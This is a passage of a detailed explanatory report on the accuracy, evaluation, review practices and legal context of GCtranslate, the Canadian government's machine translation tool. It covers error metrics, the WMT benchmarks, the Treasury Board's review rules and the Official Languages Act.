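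Messages from French to English may be harder to translate. Translators probably wrote most of the French in the archive, since departments order so little translation from French to English. Even an entirely Canadian archive may therefore contain few examples of the abbreviations and regional expressions that employees use when they write to each other in French. In Quebec, for example, *Je t'appelle tantôt* means "I'll call you in a little while". Formal French mostly uses *tantôt* in pairs, to mean "sometimes … sometimes", and in parts of France the word means "this afternoon".

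This mismatch may not be a serious problem. Informal messages tend to be short and simple, and colleagues can usually clear up a misunderstanding easily. If GCtranslate started from a commercial model, that model was probably already trained on a lot of informal writing. But if the Bureau built it from its own texts alone, the weakness could be considerable.

### Why a fluent translation can hide a mistake

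With older systems, readers could often tell from the clumsy wording that a translation needed checking. Fisher recalled that translators used to retype machine translations because the output was so unidiomatic or inaccurate, but said that it is now often more efficient to revise the machine's draft. When wording improves faster than accuracy, some errors remain but are harder for readers to notice.

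A translation can be fluent but wrong because the decoder chooses each word partly from the source text and partly from the French already written. If it mistranslates part of the source, the rest of the sentence still fits the mistake, with the right articles, endings and word order. *Il était incomplet*, for example, is grammatically correct. Fisher made the same point about misgendering, which is now more insidious because it is "disguised in nice-sounding" text.

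Making the output more fluent could make this worse. He and colleagues found that neural translation was still less fluent than human translation, and proposed adding a language model to the side that writes the target text, which could well produce better French. But a component that scores only how natural the French is cannot detect that *par écrit* is missing, because the sentence reads just as naturally without it. Somebody has to compare the French with the English to find the omission.

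## How can its accuracy be measured and compared with other translators?

The direct way to measure GCtranslate's accuracy is to have qualified people compare a random sample of its translations with the originals and count the errors. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The public evidence consists of a report of errors that gives no figures, a satisfaction rate, and studies of other translation systems. Any estimate of GCtranslate's accuracy, or of whether another translator would do better, is therefore partly guesswork.

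### Why a count of reported errors is not an error rate

MobileSyrup wrote of "a ton" of errors. Even an exact number would mean little if it came from users' reports, because it would depend on people's habits as well as on the tool:

reports = words translated × errors per word × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose employees translate 100 million words and the tool makes one error per 1,000 words, or 100,000 errors in total. If employees notice 30% of the errors and report 1% of those they notice, the Bureau receives 300 reports. It would also receive 300 if the tool made twice as many errors and employees were half as likely to report the ones they noticed. All the figures in the table are invented.

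| Case | Errors per 1,000 words | Total errors | Noticed | Reported, of those noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100,000 | 30% | 1% | 300 |
| Twice the errors, half the reporting | 2 | 200,000 | 30% | 0.5% | 300 |
| Half the errors, easier reporting | 0.5 | 50,000 | 30% | 4% | 600 |

In the last case, the Bureau makes the tool twice as accurate but also adds a convenient button for reporting errors, and the number of reports doubles.

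The number of reports gives a minimum error rate. If all 300 are genuine and describe different errors, the tool made at least one error per 333,000 words, but almost any translator, human or machine, makes errors more often than that.

The Translation Bureau has had trouble comparing its own statistics from different years. It reported 85 interruptions of interpretation services to Parliament in 2022 and 15 in 2025, but it warns that these figures may not be comparable because it began using a new tracking system in 2024.

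People also notice some kinds of error more than others. An English word left in a French paragraph is much easier to spot than a missing *par écrit* (in writing). The Translation Bureau warns that free online tools make errors of meaning that are "sometimes difficult to detect", and there is no reason to think its own tool avoids them. Users' reports will therefore overrepresent the errors that are easy to spot. The number of reports may even fall as the French becomes more fluent, without any change in accuracy.

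The Bureau's translators, rather than users, may have found the November errors. If they did so while checking a known amount of text, dividing the number of errors by the number of words checked would give an error rate. Whoever holds the underlying record could probably verify this quickly.

### Marking errors by type and severity

A simple error rate counts a stiff phrase the same as a reversed decision. Many professional evaluators avoid this by using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system for classifying translation errors. A trained reviewer compares the translation with the source text, marks each faulty word or phrase, and records its severity and type, such as mistranslation, omission, wrong terminology or awkward style. Errors that change or obscure the meaning are major, and the rest are minor. Asking a close colleague to *m'envoyer un ping* would be a minor style error,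 but dropping "in writing" from a rule about travel would be a major omission.

Each error then costs points, commonly 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. If a translation of a 2,000-word text has 6 minor errors and 2 major errors, its score is:

(6 × 1 + 2 × 5) ÷ 2,000 × 1,000 = 8 points per 1,000 words

A lower score is better, and a translation without errors scores 0.

The weights are a convention, and changing them can change which tool ranks higher. For example, a second tool might make 18 minor errors in the same text and no major ones. It would get 9 points per 1,000 words, slightly worse than the first tool's 8, although none of its errors changes the meaning. If a major error counted for 10 points instead of 5, the first tool would get 13 and the second would still get 9. A department choosing between them would probably care more about the number of major errors than about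 the total score, so an evaluation should report both.

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error and how bad it is. In careful studies, more than one person marks at least some of the text, and reviewers don't know which system produced it. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a quicker method that doesn't sort errors by type. The reviewer marks faulty words as minor or major errors, then gives the passage an overall score from 0 to 100.

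### What a random sample can establish

Nobody could mark up all 380 million words that GCtranslate had translated by June 2026, but a modest random sample would go a long way. Suppose reviewers check 400 sentences and find a major error in 20 of them, or 5%. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The margin would be almost the same if the tool had translated ten times as much, because it depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total amount translated.

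Four hundred sentences are too few to reliably detect a small improvement. If the Bureau retrained the model and the share of sentences with major errors fell from 5% to 4% in a new sample of 400, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, reviewers would need about 6,700 sentences in each sample. They could use fewer if they tested both versions on the same sentences, because neither version could then benefit from an easier sample.

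The results are also less precise if the Bureau reports each language direction separately. About 30% of GCtranslate's words go from French to English, so a sample of 400 sentences would include roughly 120 in that direction. If 5% of those had errors, the margin of error would be almost 4 percentage points.

Rare but dangerous errors are even harder to measure. If reviewers found no reversed negation in 400 sentences, the true rate could still be about 0.7%. In 380 million words, or 19 million sentences at 20 words per sentence, that would be over 130,000 sentences that mean the opposite of the original. A collection of deliberately difficult sentences, full of negations and large sums of money, is a better way to find such weaknesses, but it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

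All of this assumes that the sample comes from texts employees actually translate. The Bureau recommends the tool for informal emails and meeting notes, which are harder to collect than polished departmental reports. A proper sample would require access to employees' texts, some of them protected, and it is unclear whether the tool keeps those texts. The sentences should also come from many documents, since one document may repeat the same wrong term on every page. Reviewers need to see the paragraph around each sentence, or they will miss pronouns that refer to the wrong thing.

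### Automatic scores

Human review is slow, so developers also use programs that score translations in seconds. The best known is BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output with a "reference", a translation of the same text by a person. BLEU calculates the proportion of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four proportions, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference.

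Suppose the reference translation of "The committee did not approve the grant" is *Le comité n'a pas approuvé la subvention.* One system omits the negation and writes *Le comité a approuvé la subvention.* Another writes *La subvention n'a pas été approuvée par le comité*, which is correct but in the passive voice. The table shows how much of each output matches the reference, ignoring capital letters and counting *n'* and the full stop as words.

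| Length of run | Wrong translation: matches | Correct translation: matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 of 7 | 8 of 11 |
| 2 words | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 words | 2 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| 4 words | 1 of 4 | 0 of 8 |

The translation that reverses the decision scores 38 out of 100, after a deduction for its shorter length. The correct one scores 0, because BLEU multiplies the proportions and one of them is zero. A single sentence is a somewhat unfair test, since BLEU's inventors designed it for whole collections of text, where such accidents partly even out. But a collection can still score high when one of its sentences is missing a *pas*.

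COMET, released in 2020, is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations to predict how they would rate a new one. It processes the source text as well as the output and usually a reference, so it can recognize a correct paraphrase, and its scores match human judgments much better than BLEU's do. It can still miss a wrong number or name, and a COMET score of, say, 0.85 does not correspond to any particular number of major errors.

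Developers can also tune a system to the score, even unintentionally. Some systems produce several candidate translations and keep the one that a program similar to COMET rates highest. At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, research groups and companies have their systems translate the same texts. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that choose translations this way, and said that a more reliable human evaluation would replace it. For the next edition, WMT (2026) announced that it would not publish an automatic ranking and that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones.

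GCtranslate was trained on the Bureau's own translations, which are also the obvious references for a Canadian test. A test on archived texts would therefore partly measure memorization. Even on new texts, the tool's resemblance to the Bureau's house style would raise its BLEU score relative to an equally correct translation that was worded differently. A fair test needs texts written after the training data ends, and people to judge the translations.

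### What a 90% satisfaction rate means

The only official figure resembling a quality rating is a "user satisfaction rate exceeding 90%", in slides that the Government of Canada prepared for departments in autumn 2025. The figure appears under the June 2025 launch, so the users were presumably PSPC employees in the tool's first months. The slides don't include the number of respondents, how the Bureau chose them or the questions it asked. Employees might be satisfied with the tool's speed and still doubt its French. If the Bureau surveyed only current users, it also missed anyone who stopped using the tool after finding an embarrassing mistake.

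A better survey would not solve the main problem, which is that users often can't judge a translation's accuracy. An English speaker who translates an email into French often can't tell whether the French is right, which may be why they needed the tool. They can tell whether the translation arrived immediately, looked like French and drew no complaints. Someone reading an English translation can better judge the wording, but can't tell that a condition is missing without understanding the French original. Many federal employees are bilingual and could check both texts, but the satisfaction rate doesn't separate them from other users.

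People can also be satisfied with a tool whose mistakes they notice. PSPC's users translated about 1,250 words each on an average day. At the invented rates above (one error per 1,000 words, with 30% of errors noticed), a user would notice an error every two or three days, and most of those errors would probably be minor. Many people would accept that from a free, instant service. The satisfaction rate is decent evidence that employees found the tool useful, and it would probably have been lower if the translations had been gibberish.

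Ordinary readers may also have different preferences from translators. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) used German–English translations by ten systems from WMT's 2022 competition. It found that crowd-workers tended to mark down human translations that diverged from the reference and to favour literal machine translations. Crowd-workers are not public servants, but this is a reason not to treat readers' approval as a measure of accuracy. WMT now has professional translators compare the output with the source text.

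The European Commission has combined satisfaction surveys with stronger evidence. Its Slovene translators began using the Commission's own neural translation system in 2018. The next year, their department assessed the system's English–Slovene output with two satisfaction surveys, an analysis of reported errors and a later check of a sample (Arnejšek and Unk, 2020). The respondents were presumably translators who could read both languages, so their satisfaction was more informative than that of the average GCtranslate user.

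### Has anybody published a test of GCtranslate?

The Government of Canada does not appear to have published figures from its translators' evaluation of GCtranslate. Its announcement of the tool gave none, and neither did *Government of Canada Launches GCtranslate*, an article in the language-industry trade publication Slator. The closest thing to a finding is Lymburner's statement to MPs that the Bureau's professionals preferred GCtranslate to the tools employees had been using. That preference is hard to interpret without the number of texts, the names of the other tools or the size of the difference.

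The Translation Bureau's data for 2025–26 include the pass rate in the accreditation exam for interpreters, which 44 of 332 candidates (13.3%) have passed since October 2021. On the same page, the Bureau credits its language professionals and their data for GCtranslate's "value and reliability", but its figures for the tool cover only words, languages and the number of organizations with access.

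### The international tests

WMT runs the best-known public comparison of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 evaluation of 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organizers collected translations from the other 24, which were large language models and popular online services. The evaluation covered 30 language pairs, and people judged the translations for half of them, on texts from four or five subject areas. The organizers chose difficult texts and supplied whole documents of several paragraphs so that systems could use the context. Professional annotators marked the translations with ESA, or with MQM for two of the pairs.

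Large language models did best in the WMT 2025 comparison. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, a summary by one of the organizers (Dranch, 2025), reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most wins in the human evaluation, followed by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex, which Dranch counts as conventional neural translation services, scored below the large language models on every task. Earlier that year, Jianfei He and colleagues had ranked conventional systems above large language models, but WMT's result deserves more weight because it comes from a large direct comparison with professional judges. The winning models are now more than a year old.

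However, WMT no longer appears to cover English–French, the language pair that matters for GCtranslate. It was a standard pair in WMT's early years, but it was apparently not among the 30 pairs in 2025 and is not among the 23 listed for 2026. The organizers probably dropped it because French is comparatively easy for machines, which have huge amounts of bilingual text to learn from. If so, the gap between large language models and conventional systems may be smaller for French than for most of the languages WMT tested. The gap is also likely to be smaller for a routine email than for texts that the organizers chose for their difficulty.

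WMT has also compared machines with people. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), human translations were in the winning group for 7 of 11 language pairs. The winning group contains the translations that the evaluation could not reliably separate from the best one. In the other four pairs, at least one machine did better than the human translation. Machines have probably gained further on human translators in the two years since. But the human translations came from particular people working under particular conditions, and a Bureau translator who knows the department and can phone the writer might well do better.

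Comparing machine translators with human ones is also becoming harder. For 2026, WMT encouraged the translators who write its reference translations to work by correcting machine output, and it planned to have no human reference for many language pairs.

### Tests on Canadian text

The closest evidence on Canadian French comes from Parliament. Since 2023, the Bureau's parliamentary translators have been able to use Hawkeye, a neural translation system trained on parliamentary texts, with new data added three times a year. In *All those in favour will please say yea*, a study from the federal National Research Council, Leal-Wyss, Lothian and colleagues (2026) sent a questionnaire to 66 of these translators. The analysis covered 35 of them, of whom 26 had used Hawkeye. All had at least ten years' experience in the language industry.

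The 26 users estimated how often they saw errors of different severity. Twenty-two said that minor errors appeared "sometimes" or "often". Thirteen saw major errors "sometimes" and two saw critical errors "sometimes", but nobody saw either kind "often". The translators also mentioned invented content and trouble with idioms, long sentences, proper names, and words that refer back to something earlier in the text.

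These judgments are useful because the people making them can read both languages. They aren't error rates, since "sometimes" could mean once a day or once a month, and no reviewer counted errors in a fixed amount of text. If experienced translators sometimes see major errors from a system that specializes in one kind of text, GCtranslate probably makes them too, because it has to handle almost anything an employee types.

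The researchers also interviewed ten translators. Six said that Hawkeye did better than DeepL on parliamentary content, and four said that DeepL did better on general language. Some also said that DeepL's vocabulary was European, while Hawkeye's suited Canadian readers. These remarks give some support to Toh's claim, in the Canada School of Public Service talk, that tools without Canadian training data miss the nuances of Canadian French. However, ten people's opinions are weak evidence for choosing software, and none of the comparisons involved GCtranslate.

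Leal-Wyss and colleagues also summarize an analysis of Hawkeye's logs from May 2023 to December 2025. Translators requested a machine draft for 16% of texts at first and for about 58% by the end of 2024. Texts translated with Hawkeye needed less revision afterwards than texts translated without it. This is good evidence that a machine draft does no obvious harm when a professional corrects it, but it can't show that Hawkeye caused the difference, because translators chose when to use it and may have chosen easier texts. The analysis also doesn't measure the quality of uncorrected output, which is what GCtranslate gives employees.

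*Terminology in Neural Machine Translation* (Knowles, Larkin and colleagues, 2023) examines how well ordinary neural systems handle specialized terms in the English–French Hansard, and whether better results would justify the work of maintaining special term lists. The same questions are worth asking about GCtranslate. A term test takes relatively little work because reviewers only have to check the official terms, but it misses other errors in the sentence.

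Evidence on federal legal text is even scarcer, and there is no known published accuracy test of the Justice Department's JUSTranslate.

### Would another tool do better?

A leading large language model would probably do some of GCtranslate's work better, but nobody has shown this. If GCtranslate uses an adapted commercial neural model, as seems likely, WMT's results suggest that a leading large language model would beat it on varied or informal writing, and perhaps by more on long documents where context matters. The parliamentary interviews are consistent with this, since even DeepL, a dated, general-purpose service, impressed some translators more than a specialized system did on everyday language. The Bureau mostly recommends GCtranslate for everyday language too.

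The case for switching to a large language model is weaker for official text, where GCtranslate benefits from the Bureau's archive. Most of the translators interviewed thought that a specialized system worked better in its own field. A large language model could make up some of the difference if each request included a list of the Bureau's preferred terms. WMT planned a 2026 test of how well systems use such lists, but not in French. If GCtranslate already runs on a large language model, as one of Toh's remarks suggests, most of the argument for replacing it with one no longer applies.

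A direct comparison would take little work by the standards of the project. The Bureau could take 400 recent sentences with their surrounding text, in the same mix of languages and document types that employees translate. GCtranslate, DeepL, a current large language model and a professional translator would each translate them, and revisers would mark the results with MQM without knowing which translator produced each one. At 20 words per sentence, the four versions would total about 32,000 words, or 3% of what PSPC's employees translated on an average day in 2025.

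## Who is supposed to catch the errors?

The employee who puts a text into GCtranslate is often the only person who checks the result. A professional translator has to review "high-impact" translations, such as those for the public or for ministers. For the rest, the federal rules recommend a review but don't specify who should do it.

### From the tool to the reader

Several people have a chance to catch an error, but few of them see both the original and the translation.

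| Stage | Who is responsible | What they are supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Translation Bureau | Assess the tool's results and retrain it |
| Choosing how to translate a text | Employee | Consider what harm an error could do |
| Receiving the translation | Employee | Review it carefully |
| Sending out a high-impact text | Institution | Make sure a professional translator has reviewed it |
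| Answering a request for help | Bureau translator | Give advice or revise the translation |
| Reading the text | Nobody in particular | A reader may notice a mistake and complain |

The Bureau assesses the model in general. Its assessments may lead to a better version later, but they don't help an employee when the tool has just dropped a *pas* ("not") from their email.

The Bureau vouches for an individual GCtranslate translation only if someone asks it to. In its slides for departments, the Government of Canada told employees to consider whether they needed the Bureau "to guarantee the quality" of a translation, and recommended the revision service "for peace of mind". At Parks Canada, El-Komos told staff that they remain responsible for complying with the Official Languages Act when they use the tool, so an employee can be responsible for a French text they can't read.

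### The notice of May 21, 2026

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set out the rules on review in a notice dated May 21, 2026, almost a year after the tool's launch. Under the notice, institutions should use GCtranslate as their default AI tool for routine internal translation as soon as they have access to it. This doesn't oblige anyone to use AI instead of a translator, because "default" refers to the choice between AI tools.

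For high-impact translations, institutions "must ensure" that a professional translator reviews the text, either at the Bureau or in an equivalent service of their own. For other output, the Secretariat only "strongly recommended" a review, to ensure equal quality in both languages. It did not say that the reviewer should read both languages or be someone other than the user, so a quick look by the person who pasted in the text might count.

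The Translation Bureau's general advice on machine translation is stricter. The Bureau always recommends professional revision for output that will be distributed, because even specially trained tools make mistakes. Yet its slides list invitations to 20 colleagues as suitable for AI translation, even though sending one is distribution in the ordinary sense. The looser rule is more realistic, since nobody would wait for a reviser to approve an invitation, but it replaces a professional's check with the user's own.

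The Treasury Board had heard about the risk of errors well before the notice. Capital Current reported that Raymond Théberge, the Commissioner of Official Languages, wrote to the board's president in 2024 about bias and mistakes in AI, though he later welcomed tools like GCtranslate.

Each institution has 90 days after receiving the tool to confirm to the Secretariat that it has implemented the notice. Chief information officers have the same 90 days to report obstacles, such as a contract with another supplier. Parks Canada, which announced the tool to its staff on May 20, 2026, had until about August 18. Organizations that join at the end of the rollout, in March 2027, will have until about June. The Secretariat plans to monitor the tool's performance and to reassess the notice within two years, by May 2028.

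The confirmation covers adoption, but departments don't have to report how many high-impact texts they translated with the tool, who reviewed them or what mistakes the reviewers found. The Secretariat intends to contact senior officials in departments that don't follow its direction, including the review requirement, but it would have to learn about a missed review some other way.

### Which texts are suitable?

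The Secretariat gives only two examples of high-impact translations, so the Translation Bureau's test is more useful to employees. The Bureau asks whether an error could harm the reputation of the employee or the organization, misinform anyone, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger someone's health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. If any of these is possible, the employee should have a professional either review the AI translation or translate the text from scratch.

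The test, read literally, rules out almost everything, because nearly any mistranslated sentence could misinform somebody. The version in the slides leaves out misinformation, and the lists of documents that follow it are easier to apply. Broadly, informal internal messages are suitable for AI translation, while official and public documents are not. This fits Global News's description, before the wider trial, of a system for "low-risk and low-value documents".

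Plenty of government texts, such as briefing notes for a director and announcements to all staff, are on neither list, so the employee has to judge them. Three made-up cases show how the rules apply.

The easiest case is a meeting invitation, such as "The budget meeting has moved to Thursday at 2 p.m. in Room 410." The Bureau considers this kind of text suitable for the tool, and only its general recommendation of a review applies. Even a user who knows no French can check the time and room number, and the calendar entry will show the right day even if the translation gets it wrong. If there is still an error, a colleague will probably ask about it. Sending the tool's version after a quick look seems reasonable.

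A safety instruction for staff is a harder case. "Do not restart the pump until the supervisor has checked the line" should become *Ne redémarrez pas la pompe avant que le superviseur ait vérifié la conduite.* Without *ne* and *pas*, the French means that workers should restart the pump before the check. Under the Bureau's test, this text clearly needs a professional. The notice is less clear, because its examples of high-impact texts are for the public or ministers, and this instruction is internal. El-Komos only "strongly recommended" that Parks Canada staff consult the Bureau when an error could affect safety. Professional review may therefore seem compulsory or only recommended, depending on which document the supervisor has read.

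The safety instruction is best read as high-impact, because the danger comes from what the reader does with the text and is the same whether or not the reader works for the government. The Secretariat could settle this by adding health and safety to its examples. Urgency is a weak excuse for skipping the review, because the Bureau has an emergency service for evenings, weekends and statutory holidays. Employees can reach it by sending the document online and phoning.

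A professional translator must review the translation of a public web page, but some employees may not know this. Parks Canada's message recommended consulting the Bureau about "high-visibility content", and the next day the Secretariat made review mandatory for public-facing translations.

Practice was looser before the notice. On November 28, 2025, the federal government published a description of its AI register, disclosing that it had prepared the document with machine translation and that "human analysts" had reviewed the output (Government of Canada, 2025). It did not identify the tool or say whether any of the analysts were translators. The present rule would require at least one of them to be a translator.

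### When the user reads only one language

Users are told to review the translation carefully, but someone who knows no French can't do this fully. They can check that the numbers and names are right, that no paragraph is missing and that nothing is still in English, but not that a negative sentence is still negative. This situation is common because most of the words GCtranslate handles are translated from English to French.

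Such a user can paste the French back into the tool and compare the result with the original English. This reveals some errors but hides others, as these made-up examples show.

| Original | Faulty French | Likely English on the way back | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not restart the pump until the supervisor has checked the line. | *Redémarrez la pompe avant que le superviseur ait vérifié la conduite.* | Restart the pump before the supervisor has checked the line. | Yes |
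| Put your keys in the bin. | *Mettez vos clés dans la poubelle.* | Put your keys in the bin, or in the garbage. | Perhaps |
| The committee reviewed the application. It was incomplete. | *Le comité a examiné la demande. Il était incomplet.* | The committee reviewed the application. It was incomplete. | No |

In the last row, English uses "it" for both the committee and the application, so translating the French back into English hides the wrong pronoun and the user sees a perfect match. Translating back can also cause a false alarm if the French is correct but the tool makes a new error in the English.

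A bilingual colleague is a better check if they compare the two texts, but that takes time. Assuming, roughly, that a careful reader can check 1,000 words an hour, the average PSPC user in 2025, who translated about 1,250 words a day, would have needed an hour and a quarter of checking every day. Probably few people did this. Since most of the output is in French, the checking would mostly fall to employees who read French well.

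A different problem arises when an English speaker pastes in a colleague's French email just to understand it. The English version never goes to anyone else, so a reviewer has no chance to check it, and the colleague doesn't see it either. If the tool drops "unless", the reader acts on the wrong message. The obvious safeguard is to ask the writer whenever something important depends on the email.

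### How much would a professional reviser help?

A reviser compares the translation with its source text, so a missing negation is much easier to find. If the user and the reviser find errors independently, the number that survive is:

errors left = errors in the output × (1 − share the user catches) × (1 − share the reviser catches)

Suppose a text has 4 major errors, the user catches a quarter of them and a reviser catches 80% of the rest. On average, 4 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.6 errors remain. Without the reviser, 3 would remain. If the user can't read French and catches nothing, 0.8 would remain with a reviser and 4 without one. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why a reviser matters most when the user knows only one language.

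The formula is probably too optimistic. Errors that a bilingual user misses because the French reads so well are probably also the hardest for a reviser to catch, so the two checks aren't independent. Revisers may also be in a hurry. Antoine Hersberger, a vice-president of the union unit that represents the Bureau's translators, told Reevely and Hemmadi in May 2025 that translators had to handle ever higher volumes with AI tools, working faster and at lower quality. Hersberger was campaigning against staff cuts at the time, but it is plausible that rushed revisers miss more errors.

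Hersberger also claimed that clients who switch to AI usually return to human translators within a few months, after finding "massive mistakes or omissions". If so, users or their readers would be catching many serious errors, though late. But the Bureau's work for departments kept falling in the fiscal year that began just before the interview. There was no general return, though some clients may have come back while larger numbers left.

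### Getting a second opinion, and reporting a mistake

GCtranslate's users can turn to a service called "Ask a translator", which offers professional opinions, language advice and revision. It usually takes about one business day, which is fast for a government service but much slower than an instant translation.

The slides that advertise revision don't give a price. At the assumed speed of 1,000 words an hour, a 1,250-word text would take a reviser an hour and a quarter. A department can decide whether this is worthwhile by comparing the cost with the likely damage from an error. An hour's work is easy to justify for a safety instruction but hard to justify for an invitation.

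Neither the slides nor the government's June 2026 news release includes the number of translations that users sent for revision. Users can't have sent anywhere near all of them. At 1,000 words an hour and seven hours a day, revising the 380 million words that the tool had translated by the end of June 2026 would have taken about 230 translators 13 months of full-time work. That is a third of the Bureau's translators, who also had other work. So the human revision described in the 2026 federal budget must have included checks by ordinary employees.

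It is less obvious where a user should report a mistranslation. The slides give one email address for technical problems with GCtranslate and list two of the Bureau's portfolio managers for "quality or deadline issues". The mention of deadlines suggests the managers mainly deal with orders for human translation, but they are probably the right people to contact. Parks Canada sends its employees to its own IT service desk for technical difficulties, but a mistranslation isn't really a technical difficulty.

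Most people who notice *poubelle* will probably just change it to *bac*. The text is then correct, but the Bureau doesn't find out about the error. A useful report would include the source text, the translation and the correction, which is more work than fixing the word.

### The approvals that the project skipped

Toh acknowledged in the talk posted by the Canada School of Public Service that the pace of the project also limited the checks before launch. A large federal IT project normally begins with a submission to the Treasury Board and passes through "gates", where a committee has to approve the next stage.

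Toh argued for doing without some of these checks because large submissions take "forever" to produce anything people can use. The traditional process would have taken another two or three years, Toh said, while AI changes almost daily. Toh also wondered whether anybody reads all the documents the process generates, but accepted that the checks are meant to help the government understand risks and spend money responsibly.

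Toh did not list the steps the team skipped, but security was evidently not one of them, since Toh described waiting for approvals of the cloud infrastructure. *Delivering secure access for GCtranslate*, an article by Shared Services Canada, which provides the government's common IT services, describes how the agency built the secure sign-on that the September 2025 pilot needed to start. Neither account gives a level of accuracy that the translations had to reach before launch.

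Toh's reasoning is fairly persuasive for the first trial. PSPC's employees were probably already using free translators, so every month of delay also had a downside. The reasoning is weaker for a rollout to 350,000 people, because by then the Bureau had had most of a year to set an accuracy standard and publish the results.

### Did the rules require an impact assessment?

The Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an assistant deputy minister to examine the risks of an automated decision system in an "algorithmic impact assessment" and release the results before the system goes into production. No such assessment of GCtranslate appears to be public.

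The government probably didn't need one for the tool as a whole. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Drafting documents is outside its scope, and translating an invitation surely is too. Being a pilot would not have exempted GCtranslate, because the directive also covers pilots whose output contributes to decisions about real clients.

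Some uses of the tool are harder to classify. Suppose an officer who reads only English decides on a permit using GCtranslate's version of the applicant's French letter. Read literally, the directive covers this case, because it applies to information that a system generates and presents to an officer during a decision. But it also matters whether the system assists or replaces human judgment, and one could argue that a translation merely lets the officer exercise that judgment. The guide has no example involving translation. A program that routinely decided cases from machine translations should probably do the assessment, since a dropped "unless" could change the outcome as easily as a bad score from an algorithm.

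The privacy rules depend on a similar distinction. The Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Privacy Practices* (2024) calls for a privacy impact assessment when a program uses personal information for an administrative purpose, and a simpler "privacy protocol" when the purpose is non-administrative. The Government of Canada's *Privacy Protocol Template (Non-Mandatory)* defines a non-administrative purpose as one where the information plays no part in a decision that directly affects an individual. Translation alone seems to qualify as non-administrative. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessments* describes the full assessment as mandatory when personal information "may be used" in such a decision, and a tool approved for Protected B text could easily process such information.

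If PSPC did need a full assessment, it had to finish it before the launch and publish a summary, according to the Government of Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessments* (2024). PSPC lists its summaries in *Consulting privacy impact assessments*, and the March 2026 version did not include GCtranslate. The latest entry was for GCSurplus, which sells the government's surplus goods. GCSurplus is also the only assessment listed in the contents of PSPC's *2024 to 2025 Annual Report on the Privacy Act* (2025), but that report covers the year to March 31, 2025, so the team could have completed an assessment between then and the launch in June.

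The most likely explanation is that PSPC treated the purpose as non-administrative and wrote a protocol. The directive requires executives to publish summaries of full assessments but not of protocols, so a protocol could exist without the public knowing. PSPC may instead have completed a full assessment and not yet published the summary.

The privacy directive could still help catch a translation error in the permit case. Managers must take all reasonable measures to ensure that personal information used in a decision is accurate, and let people correct it beforehand whenever possible. If the officer showed the applicant the English version of the letter, and the applicant reads English, they could check the translation against what the French was supposed to mean.

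## What does Canadian law require of a government translation?

The Official Languages Act requires many federal texts to exist in both English and French, but it doesn't regulate who or what translates them, and it sets no limit on errors. The legal standard is equal treatment of English and French speakers. A French web page could meet or fail that standard whether GCtranslate or a professional translator drafted it.

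Parliament passed the first Official Languages Act in 1969, replaced it in 1988 and amended it heavily on June 20, 2023. Section 3.1 of the *Official Languages Act* (Government of Canada, 1985), added in 2023, makes "substantive equality" the norm for interpreting language rights. Under this norm, English and French speakers should get something of equal worth, even if that takes different treatment. *An Explanation of the Substantive Amendments to the Official Languages Act* (2026), by Justice Department lawyers Soublière, Tovar-Poitras and L’Homme, traces the standard to earlier Supreme Court rulings, so the amendment mostly wrote existing case law into the statute.

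### Which texts the Act covers

Part II of the Official Languages Act covers laws and other formal documents. Acts of Parliament (section 6), most regulations (section 7) and official instruments addressed to the public (section 12) must be in English and French. Under section 13, the two versions must come out at the same time and are "equally authoritative". Neither is legally the original, even if one is known to be a translation of the other.

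Part IV covers service to the public. Section 22 requires an institution to let people use either language with its head office, with its offices in the National Capital Region around Ottawa, and with offices elsewhere if there is significant demand. Section 27 extends this duty to written communications and related documents, which would include letters, forms and web pages.

Part V of the Official Languages Act gives federal employees the right to work in English or French in the National Capital Region and other designated areas, which include New Brunswick and parts of Ontario and Quebec. Under section 36, institutions there must provide "regularly and widely used" work documents in both languages. Elsewhere, section 35 requires only that institutions treat the two languages in a reasonably comparable way across English-majority and French-majority regions.

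Since June 20, 2025, section 36 has also covered supervision. Where it is appropriate for creating a bilingual workplace, employees in designated areas are entitled to supervision in the language of their choice, whatever the language requirements of their position. A manager who knows no French would find it hard to defend relying on GCtranslate to give feedback, because managers are expected under the same section to be able to communicate with staff in both languages, and a performance review is supposed to be a conversation.

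Most of the uses the Translation Bureau recommends for GCtranslate, such as chat messages and informal emails, probably fall outside these duties because nobody's language rights depend on them.

### A missing translation and a wrong one

An error in a French version is harder to prove than a missing French version, because somebody has to compare the English and French texts and decide how much the difference matters.

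In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the Supreme Court had to reconcile the English and French versions of a criminal law. The owner and the manager of a second-hand shop had bought goods that an undercover police officer presented as stolen, and prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The English version of the offence listed several ways of handling such property and ended with "otherwise deals with", but the French version had no equivalent phrase. The Court adopted the meaning that the two versions shared, which was the narrower French one, and upheld the acquittals because that meaning didn't cover buying the goods.

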